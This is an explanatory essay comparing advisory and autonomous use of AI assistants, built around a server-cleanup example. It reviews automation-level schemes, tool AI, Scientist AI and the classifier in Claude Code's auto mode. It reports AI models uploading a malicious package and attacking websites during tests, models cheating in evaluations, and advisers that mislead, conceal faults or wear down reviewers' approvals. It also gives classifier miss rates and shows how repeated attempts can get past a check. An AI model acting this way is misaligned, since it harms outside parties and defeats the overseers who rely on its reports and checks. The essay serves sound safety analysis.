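# Decision support or delegated autonomy for frontier AI assistants

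## What it means for an AI to advise or to act

Decision support and delegated autonomy are two ways of using an AI assistant. Under decision support, the AI informs or recommends, and a person decides what to do and does it. Under delegated autonomy, the AI chooses and carries out actions itself, within any limits people have set. A frontier AI assistant (one built on the most capable general-purpose models of its day) can usually work either way. For example, the same model might answer a question about a spreadsheet and later rewrite the spreadsheet unattended.

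Whether an AI advises or acts matters for safety because AI systems make mistakes and might also cause harm by pursuing something other than what their users or developers intend (alignment risk). Restricting an AI to advice seems like an easy way to lower both risks, since an assistant that can only write text to a person cannot itself delete a file or move money. How much protection this provides depends on what counts as advice, and people use the word loosely.

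The term "agent" also has no standard definition, according to Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and leading developers emphasize different things. OpenAI describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasizes language models directing their own processes and use of tools. The confusion also affects users. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misjudged when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have had decades longer to define their terms, and their vocabulary is more exact.

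### One task, five arrangements

Suppose that a company's production server, the machine running the live service its customers use, has almost run out of disk space, and an engineer asks an AI assistant to free some. The assistant could do any of the following:

- It lists the largest files and folders: a pile of log files, a folder of old database backups, a cache.
- It diagnoses the cause: someone left a program in debugging mode last month, and the program has written gigabytes of logs every day since.
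- It recommends deletions: remove the logs older than a week and the backups older than ninety days.
- It prepares those deletions, shows them to the engineer, and carries them out once she presses "approve".
- It deletes the files and sends her a report.

Suppose too that one of the old backups holds the only surviving copy of some customer records, and that nobody has labelled it.

The best-known ranking of such arrangements comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), whose *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* sets out ten levels at which a human operator and a computer might share the work of controlling remotely operated submersibles and their manipulator arms. Their original table ran to three pages, and most people since have used a condensed version, such as the one Gawron (2019) reprints in *Automation in Aviation*.

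At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it "suggests one alternative". At level 5 it "executes that suggestion if the human approved". At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. From level 7 up the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells the human afterwards. At level 7 it always does, at level 8 only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the human. In 1978 the top of the scale was hypothetical, because nobody had a robot that could do undersea work unaided.

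The server assistant is at level 4 if it recommends deletions, or at level 2 or 3 if it offers several plans. It is at level 5 if it deletes the files after approval, at level 6 if it announces that it will delete them in ten minutes unless someone stops it, and at level 7 if it deletes them and then reports what it did. Level 6 treats silence as consent, so if the engineer is at lunch during those ten minutes, the backup will be gone when she returns, whereas a level 5 assistant would still be waiting for her approval. The difference between levels 7 and 9 matters to anyone worried about misalignment, because at level 9 the computer controls whether a person learns that there is something to correct.

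The condensed version of the scale grades only help with choosing and executing an action, so listing files and diagnosing the fault have no proper place on it. An assistant that traced the fault to its source but proposed no remedy would be at level 1, the same level as a computer that gave no help at all.

### Three things that pass for advice

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a model in 2000 that fills this gap. As Gawron summarises it, a machine can take over four kinds of work, known as the stages of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A designer can automate each stage lightly or fully, independently of the others. In the server example, listing the large files belongs to the first stage, diagnosing the problem to the second, recommending deletions to the third, and deleting the files to the fourth.

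People call an AI "advisory" when it works at any of the first three, but the engineer's job differs greatly among them. If the AI gives her only the list, she has to work out why the disk filled up and what she can safely delete. She will probably open the backup folder, because she has no other way to decide. If it gives her the diagnosis, she has less to find out, and she may see that she can leave the backups alone, switch off the debugging mode and clear the logs it produced. If it gives her a recommendation, she only has to say yes or no, and she can say yes without opening anything.

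Even an AI that only supplies information shapes the decision. Sorting the list by size puts the backups near the top without showing the engineer how valuable they are. If the assistant leaves a folder out, she is unlikely to think of it. But the person still has more of the reasoning to do and more chances to notice a problem.

The degree of automation combines the two schemes by measuring how much of the work the machine does overall, counting both how many stages it covers and how fully it covers them. Researchers who pool experiments on automation failure use it to rank systems, but it doesn't measure how far apart they are, and some pairs can't be ranked at all. An assistant that deletes files on approval clearly automates more than one that only recommends the same deletions. But an assistant that runs a thorough, unattended diagnosis and stops there can't be ranked against one that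 makes a crude diagnosis and then suggests a single file to delete, because there is no agreed way to weigh doing more at an earlier stage against reaching a later one.

### Who presses delete

The most important distinction in the server example is between recommending a deletion and deleting after approval. Unfortunately, "human in the loop" covers both. Endsley and Kiris's 1995 scheme, which Gawron also describes, separates the two. In its "decision support" mode, the system makes suggestions, and the human decides and acts. In its "consensual" artificial intelligence mode, the system decides and acts with the human's agreement. The consensual mode is an approval gate, a point at which the AI has an action ready and will carry it out once a person consents.

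True decision support and an approval gate differ in what the assistant is able to do. Decision support needs only read access to the server. An approval gate requires an assistant that can delete, and only the consent step stops it from doing so. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use "agency" for an AI's capacity to act, which depends on its tools, and "autonomy" for the extent to which its designers mean it to operate without user involvement. Removing the delete permission therefore lowers agency, while adding an approval prompt lowers only autonomy. Feng and colleagues also warn against overestimating how much the prompt reduces risk. Some developers' safety frameworks would rate an agent that can earn money alone as riskier than one that can't, but if the second agent needs only a single approval to succeed, the two carry similar risks.

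The other difference is that a person who only takes advice still carries out the work herself. An engineer who deletes files by hand has to go to the folder, where she may notice a date or a file name that makes her stop. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that carrying out the work keeps people ready to step in. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested thirty people on a simulated control task, divided into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Automating the implementation helped performance most, but only while everything ran normally. When the automation failed, people who had not been doing the implementation themselves recovered less well.

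The same experiment is evidence against a simple rule that less automation leaves the human better informed. When the machine made the selection, participants had a lighter workload and understood the situation better, although performance improved only slightly. However, this was a laboratory task in which the machine failed only by breaking down, so no participant faced a machine that worked properly towards the wrong goal.

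An engineer can also turn decision support into something very like an approval gate without anyone changing a setting. If the assistant writes a deletion command and she pastes it into a terminal unread, she has decided and acted only formally. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, calls an operator who merely passes on a computer's instructions a "transducer", a device that converts one signal into another, and adds that the computer might as well drive a more reliable one. The engineer's involvement adds protection only to the extent that she decides for herself whether to run the command.

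The reviewer can also be an automated action check, which is a separate model or rule that reviews each action an agent proposes and allows or blocks it. A very simple example is a rule against deleting anything in the backup folder. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer, human or automated, stops before they take effect. If the engineer reviews ten proposed harmful deletions in a year and refuses seven, her catch rate is 70 per cent. Researchers who study approval prompts try to measure this rate for real people.

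### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues focus instead on what is left for the user to do. They describe five user roles, ordered by increasing AI autonomy, and specify the controls a developer must provide for each.

As an *operator*, the engineer plans the clean-up herself and asks the assistant to do parts of it. The assistant acts only when she invokes it or approves. As a *collaborator*, she shares both the planning and the work with the assistant. It drafts a plan, and she edits it, handles the backups herself and leaves the logs to the assistant. For this role, the developer must provide a shared view of progress and a way to pass control in both directions, so that the engineer can take over the assistant's part at any moment.

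As a *consultant*, she may lose that power. The assistant plans and does most of the work, and asks her for knowledge and preferences. She can pause it and request changes. She needs a way to give fuller answers than a yes-or-no button allows. In the server case, asking her "How long does the company have to keep these backups?" might save the customer records, where asking "Delete 14 files?" might not.

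As an *approver*, she hears from the assistant only when it gets stuck, needs a credential or reaches an action that requires her sign-off. She can set these conditions in advance, but Feng and colleagues note that the agent may not be able to tell reliably which actions are consequential. An assistant that mistakes old backups for clutter would delete them without asking her. As an *observer*, she can read the activity log, and her only control is an emergency off switch, which would stop further deletions but not restore what was already deleted.

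| What the assistant does | Who deletes | Latest stage automated | Level in Sheridan and Verplank | Role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists large files | Engineer | Acquiring information | 1 | Operator |
| Diagnoses the cause | Engineer | Analysing information | 1 | Operator |
| Recommends deletions | Engineer | Selecting an action | 2 to 4 | Operator |
| Deletes after approval | Assistant | Implementing the action | 5 | Operator or approver |
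| Deletes and reports | Assistant | Implementing the action | 7 | Observer |

The schemes' categories do not match one to one. All three kinds of advice fall under the operator role, which is broader than decision support because an operator may also tell the assistant to delete a particular file. "Deletes after approval" could describe either an operator or an approver, even though the engineer sees the same button in both cases. She is an operator if she runs the clean-up and the assistant must ask before every step, but an approver if the assistant runs it and stops only at the deletions it considers serious. The collaborator and consultant roles have no row of their own because they concern who makes the plan, which neither of the older schemes describes well.

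In June 2025, Feng and colleagues named a released or demonstrated system for every role, from Microsoft Copilot for operators to The AI Scientist, a research-automation system, for observers. They treat the level of autonomy as the developer's decision. A developer can keep a very capable model under an operator or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. They recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that requires expertise and the approver role for long runs of minor decisions. They suspect that the risks of the observer role outweigh its benefits in most cases.

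### Bainbridge's ironies

All of these schemes assume that the person can do the job left to her. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, raised the classic doubt about this in a paper on process industries such as chemicals and power, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates everything he can and leaves the operator whatever he could not work out how to automate. The remaining tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and the automation has removed the practice that both need.

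Monitoring an automated process can leave people poorly prepared to take it over. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet a takeover usually means that something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than an ordinary day does. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a process only by acting on it and seeing what follows. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that those who controlled a process by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator answering an alarm doesn't have that long.

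Monitoring is no easier. Vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more serious problem is that the operator must check decisions the company gave to the computer because it makes them faster or better than she does, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator can judge whether the results look acceptable, but if human judgement was inadequate to begin with, it is unclear how much that acceptance is worth.

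Her argument also covers advice. Someone who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than someone who worked out the steps alone, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". An engineer who has accepted recommended deletions for two years has practised accepting recommendations rather than deciding what to delete.

Bainbridge's concerns about hidden faults carry over to AI assistants better than those about time pressure. Process plants and aircraft put people under severe time pressure, but the engineer with a filling disk may well have an hour to think, and Bainbridge granted that humans without such pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and observed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. An assistant that quietly cleared the logs every night would hide the debugging fault until the disk filled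 between clean-ups. Bainbridge was describing accidental concealment, and her evidence doesn't test the case of a misaligned AI, which might conceal a problem because doing so served its aim.

Human-factors researchers have names for the separate parts of the worry:

- **Situation awareness** is a person's grasp of what is happening in a system, what it means and what will happen next. The engineer has it if she knows that the disk is nearly full, that debugging logs are the reason, and roughly when it will run out.
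- **Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity** is the loss of situation awareness and readiness to step in that comes from not doing the work oneself.
- **Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation, or its silence, in place of one's own checking. If the assistant raises no warning about the backup folder, she takes the folder to be safe to clear.
- **Skill degradation** is the decline of an ability a person once had, through lack of practice.

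A new recruit who never learned to manage a disk by hand has a different problem, which Bainbridge also foresaw. The first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, and the new systems were "riding on their skills". Later generations of operators would not have those skills.

### How the backup could be lost

Suppose the customer records are now gone. The assistant may have made an honest error, mistaking the old backup for a duplicate while trying to do what the engineer wanted.

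The assistant may instead have taken a misaligned action. Perhaps its training had rewarded it for freeing space, and it deleted the backup despite every indication that the company needed the records. The backup is gone in either case, so a single incident may not show whether the cause was an honest error or misalignment. A larger set of incidents could show the difference, since honest errors would not be expected to favour one outcome, while misaligned actions would tend to favour the same one and, if the system were capable enough, might cluster where nobody was checking.

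In another version of this case, the assistant deleted nothing. It told the engineer that newer backups covered everything in the old one, left out its reasons for doubt, and she deleted the old backup herself. Whether a misleading recommendation comes from a mistake or from misalignment, the harm happens through a person's decision, so withdrawing the assistant's delete permission does not prevent it. Similarly, Feng and colleagues suggest that when an agent's actions require approval, a misaligned agent could gradually persuade disengaged users to approve riskier and riskier ones.

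The last kind of failure happens gradually. After some years of relying on the assistant, nobody at the company knows which backups matter, how to restore one, or how to run the server without it. The staff may still have the off switch, a full activity log and a veto over every deletion, but they have lost the ability to correct the AI because they no longer know enough to use these controls well. This can happen whether the assistant advises or acts, even if it never makes a mistake. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their human operators, because those operators rarely have to step in.

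## The case for keeping AI advisory

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of future AI. The institute expected a machine far more intelligent than people to maximise some fixed measure of success, and it wanted to find one that would be safe. Karnofsky (2012) thought this plan was dangerous. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent, even if a hundred experts had checked the argument for safety, because people would be switching on an all-powerful machine without having tested the theory. He preferred an AI that works out the best action and leaves people to carry it out.

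### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model. It compares routes, scores them on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called this kind of software a "tool" and contrasted it with an "agent". Both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action, its probable results, and the other actions that scored well.

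In the server example, a tool might report that deleting the old backups would free the most space, that nobody could restore anything from them afterwards, and that clearing the debugging logs would free nearly as much. The engineer would learn much more from this than from an "approve" button. *Tools versus agents*, a later post about Karnofsky's distinction, describes a more extreme case in which an AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans, killing all humans or curing all diseases. A person reading both could easily choose between them, but an agent would carry out whichever scored higher.

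Karnofsky also made the stronger claim that a tool "has no motivations and no driving utility function of any kind". It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick people deliberately. He distinguished such a tool from an "oracle", which has goals and answers questions while people try to keep it contained.

Karnofsky also answered the objection that an AI needs data to score its options, and that collecting data is already a way of acting. He replied that a tool would treat its data as fixed, apart from a few safe, pre-set ways of fetching more, and would recommend any further collection to a person. People could later drop particular review steps once it was clear that the process worked. So even this early advisory proposal allowed people to grant a machine some autonomy, one narrow task at a time. Another objection was that people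 would build agents anyway, to gain power over their rivals. He thought the answer was security measures to stop them.

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* summarises two replies, which later sections discuss. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that tool AI is not trivial to build, and the writer Gwern argues that tools would be less intelligent and less efficient than agents.

### The argument, premise by premise

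By 2025 companies were selling AI agents, and the debate had turned to how much control to give them. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) reviewed recent products and research and concluded that the risk to people grows with the control a user hands over. They oppose developing fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They prefer "semi-autonomous" systems, which leave people some control, though they say the balance of risk and benefit depends on the task and on what the human does.

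Mitchell and colleagues reach a weaker conclusion than Karnofsky. They could accept an assistant that deletes files after approval, while Karnofsky wanted one that doesn't delete files at all. But if risk rises with every bit of control handed over, their reasoning favours advice wherever advice would be enough. The full argument for advice depends on several premises, most of them at least partly empirical.

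The most basic premise is that harm requires an action. A deletion command on a screen destroys nothing until someone runs it. The premise is close to a logical point for harms like a deleted file, but less so for harm to the reader, since a chatbot that flatters a vulnerable person's dangerous beliefs may hurt them with words alone. How much harm an AI can do by persuading people is an empirical question for the section on the case that advice can do the same harm.

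The next premise is that a person stands between the recommendation and the action. This is true of decision support by definition, but a company that sets up an advisory assistant in January may have given it permission to delete by June because the engineers got tired of copying commands. Whether this tends to happen is also an empirical question, which we cover in the section on whether an advisory arrangement stays advisory.

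The argument depends most on this person stopping enough of the bad recommendations. Even a modest catch rate prevents some harm that an assistant acting with no reviewer would cause, but an automated action check with a higher catch rate would do better. It also matters which proposals she misses. The unlabelled backup looks just like the harmless ones, so she could easily miss the worst proposal of the year. Karnofsky's tool would help by showing her the likely consequences and the alternatives, if she read them. The section on whether people stop bad proposals before they take effect covers measured catch rates.

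Advice is also slower, and its supporters count this as an advantage because the delay leaves time to correct mistakes. Before the engineer decides, a colleague might remember the old backup, or the engineer might try restoring it. An agent could have deleted it, and the backups on forty other servers, before anyone looked. However, extra time only helps someone who understands the situation well enough to use it, and delay is a disadvantage when the disk will be full in ten minutes. The section on whether people can take over when the AI fails examines how well they do so.

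Finally, an advisory AI leaves a person responsible. If the engineer deletes the backup, her employer knows whom to ask about it, and she has a reason to be careful. The claim that a person ought to answer for such decisions is moral, and no experiment will settle it. But she can meaningfully answer for a decision only if she still knows enough to have made a different one. Without that knowledge, she is responsible on paper but acts as Bainbridge's "transducer". Whether advisory use preserves that knowledge is an empirical question, discussed in the section on skills.

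### What acting agents have done

AI agents have recently taken actions that an AI adviser could not have taken by itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations in which testers told Anthropic's Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and an internal research model attacked other outside systems. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that released versions have. The Next Web attributes the incidents to the faulty setup rather than to a model deciding to break out. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

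Under decision support, a model could have written the same malicious package, but a person would have had to upload it and might have noticed that the library was the real one. These incidents support keeping models away from real systems, but they also show that an organisation can wrongly believe it has done so.

Testers have also measured how often agents break the rules of a task. Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of text in a simulated environment by a set route. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tested tried shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent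 of runs. If that rate held in ordinary use, a company running the agent a thousand times a week could expect about 141 cheating runs.

Cheating on a test harms nobody directly, and a model with no long-term aim can cheat because it was trained to finish tasks. These results also cover only agents. An adviser with the same tendency couldn't take a forbidden action, but it could tell an engineer that it had checked the backups when it hadn't. Measuring how much harm an advisory arrangement prevents would require running the same model on the same tasks as an agent and as an adviser.

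### Withholding permissions and removing goals

People who argue for advisory AI often conflate the claim that it is safer to withhold permissions from a model, which may or may not have goals of its own, with the claim that developers could train a model that has no goals. Karnofsky had little reason to separate the two because his example, Google Maps, has no goals and can't act on its own suggestions. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out, which would let programmers leave out the step of carrying them out.

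Today's assistants have no separate scoring routine that a programmer could connect to a display instead of an "execute" command, because developers train the language model end to end. Developers can still deny the model tools, but a frontier model with read-only access to a server keeps whatever tendencies its training gave it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. They think removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. An AI is goal-directed, in their sense, if it prefers one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program trained only to estimate how likely it is that a photograph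 shows a cat is not, unless someone gives it a preference between outcomes.

Withholding permissions reduces an AI's ability to affect the world, but cannot eliminate it if people listen to the AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an AI confined to a sealed computer can affect the world through its operators, and that a system which only answers questions influences the decisions of the people who ask them. A system with goals can pursue them through its answers, so Bengio and colleagues want to remove the goals too.

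### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Scientist AI is a proposed system trained to explain and predict the world without trying to change it. The 2025 paper proposing it attributes the risk of misaligned goals to the two main ways of training current models. Imitating human text may teach a model to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results, may teach it to pursue those results in ways nobody intended. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a different kind of training would avoid both problems.

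The first step is to rewrite the training data so that it separates facts from claims. As *AI Safety* (2026) explains, if a company has said its product is safe, the data records only that the company said so on a certain date, not whether it was right. In the server example, "the March backups are redundant" would become "a wiki page edited in April says that the March backups are redundant". Only things like direct measurements, computer outputs and proofs go in as facts.

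Next, developers train a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, given all this data. The target is what probability theory calls the Bayesian posterior. Each possible explanation of the data gets a weight according to

P(explanation | data) ∝ P(data | explanation) × P(explanation)

so an explanation counts for more if it fits the data well and if it was plausible to begin with. Simpler explanations start with more weight. The Predictor then averages over the explanations instead of betting on one. Suppose the evidence gives a 60 per cent chance that the old backup is a duplicate and a 40 per cent chance that it is the only copy. An honest Predictor would report a 40 per cent chance that deleting it loses the records. A system that simply went with the likelier explanation would call the deletion safe.

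"Consequence-invariant" training is meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals by never rewarding it for what happens after people use its answers. Training an assistant on engineers' approval rewards it for sounding reassuring, because reassured engineers click "approve". The Predictor instead learns only from a fixed set of data. If two versions were equally accurate, but using one led companies to buy more storage, the training could not favour either. Developers may add what happened after deployment to the data for a later version, but only as more facts to explain. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which would make it harder for it to carry out a plan over time.

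The last step is to put ordinary, inspectable code around the Predictor. Before releasing an answer, this code checks how much doing so would raise the chance of some specified harm, compared with saying nothing, and withholds the answer if the rise is too large. It measures the rise in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the harm happens and the chance that it doesn't. On this scale, going from a 1 to a 2 per cent risk is a rise of about 0.7, while going from 50 to 51 per cent is a rise of only 0.04, so the code is very sensitive to increases in small risks. The rule assumes that saying nothing is the safe choice, which may be false when the disk is about to fill up.

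Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

They group possible Predictors by training score, and R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins. C is the most that training could multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny because a large-scale harm would need the Predictor to call many dangerous things safe in a coordinated way. In one of their examples, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly clears 100 of its messages to each user. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training does not reward a Predictor for being dangerous.

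The example is only an illustration, since errors in a real neural network are unlikely to be independent. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but nobody can directly calculate C or R for a real system. Testers could show that R is too big by finding many dangerous Predictors, but finding none wouldn't prove that R is small. The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so a Predictor with no goals could still mistakenly tell the engineer that the old backup is a duplicate.

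### Whether anyone can build it, and whether anyone would use it

The plan for Scientist AI is much more developed than its implementation. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had tested the necessary methods only on narrow problems, with networks much smaller than frontier models. The 2026 paper specifies what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Because consequence-invariance is hard to check from a system's behavior, as the paper concedes, a buyer would have to trust the developer's account of the training.

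Even if someone built the system, it might not work. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that it would run into the same alignment failures as agents, and that the method has practical and theoretical shortcomings. One known difficulty is that a prediction can make itself true. If a trusted AI forecasts a bank run, customers may rush to withdraw their money, but a forecast of calm might have been just as accurate. A Predictor that could choose between the two forecasts would have some power over events. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, and the 2026 paper has the surrounding code make the choice, under rules that people can inspect.

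Another difficulty is that a network's answers might not reveal everything it has learned. According to a summary of a talk by Bengio in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he holds that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That would be a big improvement on an adviser with goals, but an engineer could still lose her backup because the adviser left something out.

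Even a system that worked might not be competitive. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or differ greatly from the standard method for training the best models. The long-term plan for Scientist AI is to train it from scratch, without the reinforcement learning that helps make current models good agents. Its designers hope it will need less real-world data and that extra computing power will make it more accurate and safer.

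Critics also say that a competitive AI has to run experiments, use tools and adapt, which a pure predictor can't do. Bengio and colleagues reply that the surrounding code, or people, can do these things while the Predictor stays free of goals. This answers the worry that the system could only answer questions, but it doesn't show that the system would do the work as well or as efficiently as an agent trained to do it. The paper leaves the design of such an agent for later.

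A company can withhold permissions from any model now, without any of this research. Doing so guards against honest mistakes as well as misaligned behavior. But the protection depends on the person who reads the advice, and it gives them no assurance that the advice is honest.

Scientist AI's designers accept that some companies may deploy powerful agents rather than keep AI advisory, and they propose using the system to check those agents' actions automatically. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the chance that it would cause harm under any plausible reading of the safety rules, and the action is blocked if the risk exceeds a set threshold. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The designers say that the checker must be at least as capable as the agent, and that it is still unclear how well this would work against an agent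 that hides its goals. The Predictor still only gives advice, but to a program, and a threshold that people chose in advance replaces the engineer's yes or no.

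## The case for delegating within limits

Companies already sell agents that work roughly as Scientist AI's designers suggest, with an ordinary language model checking the riskier actions. Supporters accept that agents make mistakes, but argue that asking people about every step wastes their limited attention. They think limits on permissions and on irreversible actions can contain most of the harm, and that an automated check can prevent much of the rest without the fatigue that affects human reviewers.

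### Spending attention where it matters

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Over time, people stopped paying close attention to what they approved, a problem Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). More agents would make this worse. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write that one way such systems fail is that oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

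By August 2026 users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that they still read plans, even if many of the rejections may have been about taste rather than danger. A long job might involve one plan and a hundred commands, so supporters of delegation would rather have the engineer read the plan properly than approve each command.

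A rough calculation shows when it pays to ask her about a single action:

chance of harm × catch rate × size of the loss > cost of the review

Suppose that one proposed deletion in a thousand is harmful, that the engineer catches 70 per cent of the harmful ones, and that each review costs a dollar of her time. If the worst outcome is losing a cache that costs $50 to rebuild, a review saves 3.5 cents on average. If it is losing customer records worth $500,000, a review saves $350. Reviewing cache deletions therefore costs more than it saves, and it may also lower her catch rate on backups. But to skip only those reviews, someone has to know what each deletion would destroy, and nobody has labelled the old backup.

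### Permissions and reversibility

Permission limits control what an agent can access. The guiding principle, which security engineers call "least privilege", is to give a program only the access its current task needs. If a company gives an assistant an account that can delete files only in the log folder, the assistant can't delete backups stored elsewhere, however badly it misunderstands a request.

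Limits based on reversibility let the assistant act as long as people can undo the result. Programmers can already undo changes with version control, which keeps earlier copies of their code. On the server, the assistant could move old files to a holding folder for thirty days instead of deleting them (though if the disk is full, the folder would have to be on another machine). If it moves a file that people still need, they lose only the time it takes to notice and restore it, provided someone notices within the thirty days.

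Undoing an agent's actions works much better for damaged files than for leaked information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system that shows an agent what each command has changed and lets the agent reverse it. On 102 tasks in which a tool deleted or overwrote a file, the system cut harmful outcomes from 71.6 to 35.3 per cent. On 682 tasks with more varied dangers, including leaks, the agent did harm in 21.2 per cent of runs with the system and 19.7 per cent with no approval step. That difference is too small to show that the system made things worse, but it clearly didn't help. As Wu and colleagues point out, nobody can recall a credential once an agent has sent it.

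### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is Anthropic's attempt to combine these limits with an automated check. Anthropic released it as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. By December it was the default for interactive terminal sessions on current versions generally, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

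When the agent proposes an action, the software goes through a fixed order:

1. It applies any rules the user or company has written, which can forbid an action, allow it or require a person's approval. It sets aside very broad permissions, such as one allowing any Python command, because they would let almost anything skip the check.
2. It allows reading files and editing most files in the project folder, where version control usually makes mistakes easy to reverse.
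3. It sends everything else to the check, including most shell commands and web requests.

The check runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The default rules block many actions, including mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to a production system, and permanent destruction of files that existed before the session.

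The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons through whatever the first flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4 per cent.

The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the catch rate fell from about 93 to 83 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full check could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

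Consent matters because a user can lift most blocks by asking for the exact action. If the engineer only said "free some disk space" and the assistant tried to delete the old backups, the check should block the deletion under the default rules, because the files predate the session and she never mentioned them. If she wrote "delete every backup older than ninety days", the check would allow the deletion and the customer records would be lost. The check receives her messages and the agent's commands but not the contents of files, so it cannot tell that one backup is unique.

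Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from the check, so that the agent can't use them to get something approved. The check did worse in tests when Anthropic included those explanations and command output.

### After a block

A blocked agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. The user is notified and can approve the blocked action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This fallback matters because a persistent agent can make several attempts. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one getting through in three attempts would be 43 per cent.

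When an agent runs unattended, it has no one to ask about a blocked action. In March, Anthropic's software ended an unattended run once it reached the limit on blocked actions. Under the later rules in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the action is still blocked but the agent keeps working. This prevents false alarms from ending a long job, but it also means that repeated blocks no longer force the agent to stop.

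Some actions stay blocked in auto mode even if the user asks for them. The built-in rule blocks sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command herself. Companies can add their own absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic warns that they will discard the built-in rule if they write a new list without including the defaults.

A user can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've reviewed this". The check enforces that limit, but the limit may be lost if the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message containing it. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

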